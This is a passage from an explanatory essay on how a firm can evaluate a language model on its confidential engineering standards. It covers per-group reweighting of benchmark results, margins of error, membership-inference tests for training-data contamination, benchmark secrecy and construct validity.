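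*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Published error bars can also mislead. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

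### Results by group and the firm's own mix

An average over all the internal questions can hide a weakness on one kind of question. The firm should sort its questions into groups before the test and report each group separately. It can then weight the groups by how often its engineers ask each kind of question. It might estimate this from a month of real queries. The table shows the invented results by group, with the document supplied.

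| Group | Questions in the test | Accuracy | Share of real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public standard | 400 | 92% | 30% |
| Internal rule on a point the public standard leaves open | 200 | 88% | 20% |
| Internal rule that changed this year | 120 | 80% | 10% |
| Internal rule that contradicts the public standard | 80 | 60% | 40% |

The model answers 86% of the 800 test questions correctly. On the firm's own mix, the expected accuracy is

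0.3 × 92 + 0.2 × 88 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 77.2%

This applies the mixture formula from the first section to four groups instead of two. The reweighted figure is more relevant but less precise. Its margin of error is about 4.5 points, compared with just over 2 for the raw average, because one group of 80 questions gets 40% of the weight. Writing 240 more questions for that group would cut the margin to about 2.6 points.

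The query log may not represent next year's work, so the firm should try several sets of weights. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) does this with four public benchmarks and treats small differences between weighted scores as inconclusive. Splitting results into groups also creates more comparisons. Testing five models on four groups takes 20 tests, which at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average if no real differences existed. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

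Grading enough answers in every group can be expensive. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses cheap signals, such as an automatic judge's scores, to make the estimates for each type of task more precise.

Some researchers reweight individual questions instead of groups. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, weight each existing result by the prompt's probability in the new mix divided by its probability in the old one. They predicted CodeLlama models' scores on new coding benchmarks this way, with an average error of 1.1% for code correctness. The method works only if every kind of prompt in the new mix could also appear in the old one, so reweighting a benchmark with no internal questions can't predict accuracy on them.

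The method also estimates those probabilities from the text of the prompts. The public and internal pump questions have almost the same wording, so the method could treat results on one as good evidence about the other, even though the model knows only the public answer. Weights for this purpose have to depend on where the answer comes from.

In theory, unweighted benchmarks should overstate a model's reliability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* represents a model's knowledge as points along a line, with errors growing in the gaps between them. Suppose one gap has length 1 and another has length 9. A benchmark with one question per gap weights them equally, for an average length of 5. If a user's tasks are spread evenly along the line, nine out of ten fall in the longer gap, and the average length is 8.2. This result assumes an even spread, but real users may ask mostly about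 well-covered subjects.

### Showing that the material is outside the training data

The four-cell test assumes that the model never trained on the internal standard. Developers rarely disclose enough to confirm this, so the document's history is the most useful evidence. An edition written after the model's release cannot be in its training data. For an older edition, the firm can search the web for distinctive sentences and check whether suppliers or staff ever uploaded a copy.

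If the firm is still unsure whether the real edition was in the training data, it can invent a new edition with different limits and ask the model about the limits in both without providing either text. A model that does much better on the real edition has probably learned something about it, unless the real limits are easier to guess. If it does badly on both, the real edition could still have been in its training data, since models often fail to recall facts that appear in only a few documents. Such a rare document still counts as outside the training data for the purpose of measuring the gap.

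Membership inference is a more direct approach that looks for signs in a model's behavior that it was trained on a particular text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes two common versions. One checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well, sometimes in comparison with a second model. The other gives the model the beginning of the text and compares its continuation with the original.

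Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how well such methods work when researchers know which documents were in the training data. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, replacing some of the data with the chosen documents. The institute's own run otherwise used the same data, so it showed how the model would have turned out without the insertions.

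Even with this ideal comparison, the main method caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents. Methods that used no comparison model did little better than chance. Collections of documents were much easier to detect. The researchers needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on the inserted documents, or 87 pairs when the comparison model was a published version from before the training stage.

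A firm that tests a leading commercial model will usually have neither a close comparison model nor the full token probabilities, so a negative result from membership inference is almost no evidence of whether a particular internal standard was in the training data. A positive result doesn't prove that the standard was included, because training on similar documents can also make a document more predictable. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, this effect on scientific papers left out of the training data was larger than the extra effect of inserting a paper.

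### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping questions private prevents models from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI's audit found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set, but nobody outside Scale AI can check the private one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that it is harder to judge what a benchmark measures without results for individual questions. Readers who see only an average can't tell if ten faulty questions produced most of a model's errors.

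Benchmark builders can compromise between secrecy and openness by publishing a random sample of the questions, letting independent reviewers inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and releasing old questions when they replace them. They can also publish each private question's result, group and length without its text. A firm with a confidential standard may have to rely on reviewers, who should come from outside the team that chose the model.

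The coin flip that Banaei and colleagues used would also help monitor leaks. Test builders could write questions in matched pairs, publish one from each pair at random and keep the other private. If a later model does clearly better on the published questions, training on them is the likely reason, because chance decided which ones became public. Equal scores wouldn't rule out training on the same type of question, which can raise scores on both halves, as it did in the murder-mystery experiment.

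A tester who runs a commercial model over the internet sends the test questions to its developer, so they are not fully secret. The tester should check that the contract forbids the developer from training on the questions, and should write new ones for later rounds.

### Claims about general competence

Some researchers doubt that better test design can justify the broader claims people base on benchmarks. Fodor argues that scores are a poor guide to general competence. Developers optimize for popular benchmarks, which makes the scores much less useful as measurements. Few benchmark builders show that their tasks predict success at useful work, and small changes to a question can lower accuracy. He cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of fixed public physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. On school arithmetic, adding an irrelevant detail lowered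 the reasoning model o1-preview's score by 17 points.

Those models are old, and the new physics questions may also have been harder. In early 2025, Fodor doubted that reasoning models had overcome these limits, which has been hard to maintain since models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with computer-checked proofs in October 2026. But his argument about measurement applies to strong models too. A very capable model can still lack a company's pump limit, and you can't detect that from a high score on public questions.

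A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. To test this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If tests of "reasoning" and "knowledge" measured separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same ability.

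One broad ability could explain why all the rankings are similar, but so could model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the common factor in earlier analyses was often a stand-in for size. His statistical model separates size from ability and predicts scores on held-out benchmarks better than models based on size trends. Those benchmarks were new to his statistical model, but not necessarily to the language models. None of this evidence shows whether a high score carries over to unpublished material.

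Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why more questions of the same kind can't show which description of a model's ability is correct. Success on a legal test fits "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions about supplied text" equally well. Both descriptions imply the same results on the test but different results on other work. For the firm, the rival descriptions are "can apply engineering standards" and "can apply engineering standards it has trained on". The four-cell test can distinguish between them, unlike a test that uses only the public standard.

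*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test too weak to establish reasoning can still support "better-scoped claims". The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. In the paper's example, a model's success on olympiad mathematics problems is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

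The reply is persuasive, but it requires evaluators to accept narrow conclusions. The pump company could claim that, with the right pages in its prompt, one version of one model answers about 77% of its engineers' usual questions correctly, give or take 4.5 points. Another sample of questions could prove that claim wrong. The claim doesn't cover the company's search engine, which may return the wrong pages, or its engineers, who may not notice a wrong limit. Reynolds points out that separate studies of such steps don't automatically combine into a conclusion about the whole process. For example, engineers who learn to catch errors in a trial where the model is usually wrong may miss more errors when it is usually right. The company has to test the search engine, the model and the engineers together to find out how often a wrong limit reaches a finished pump.
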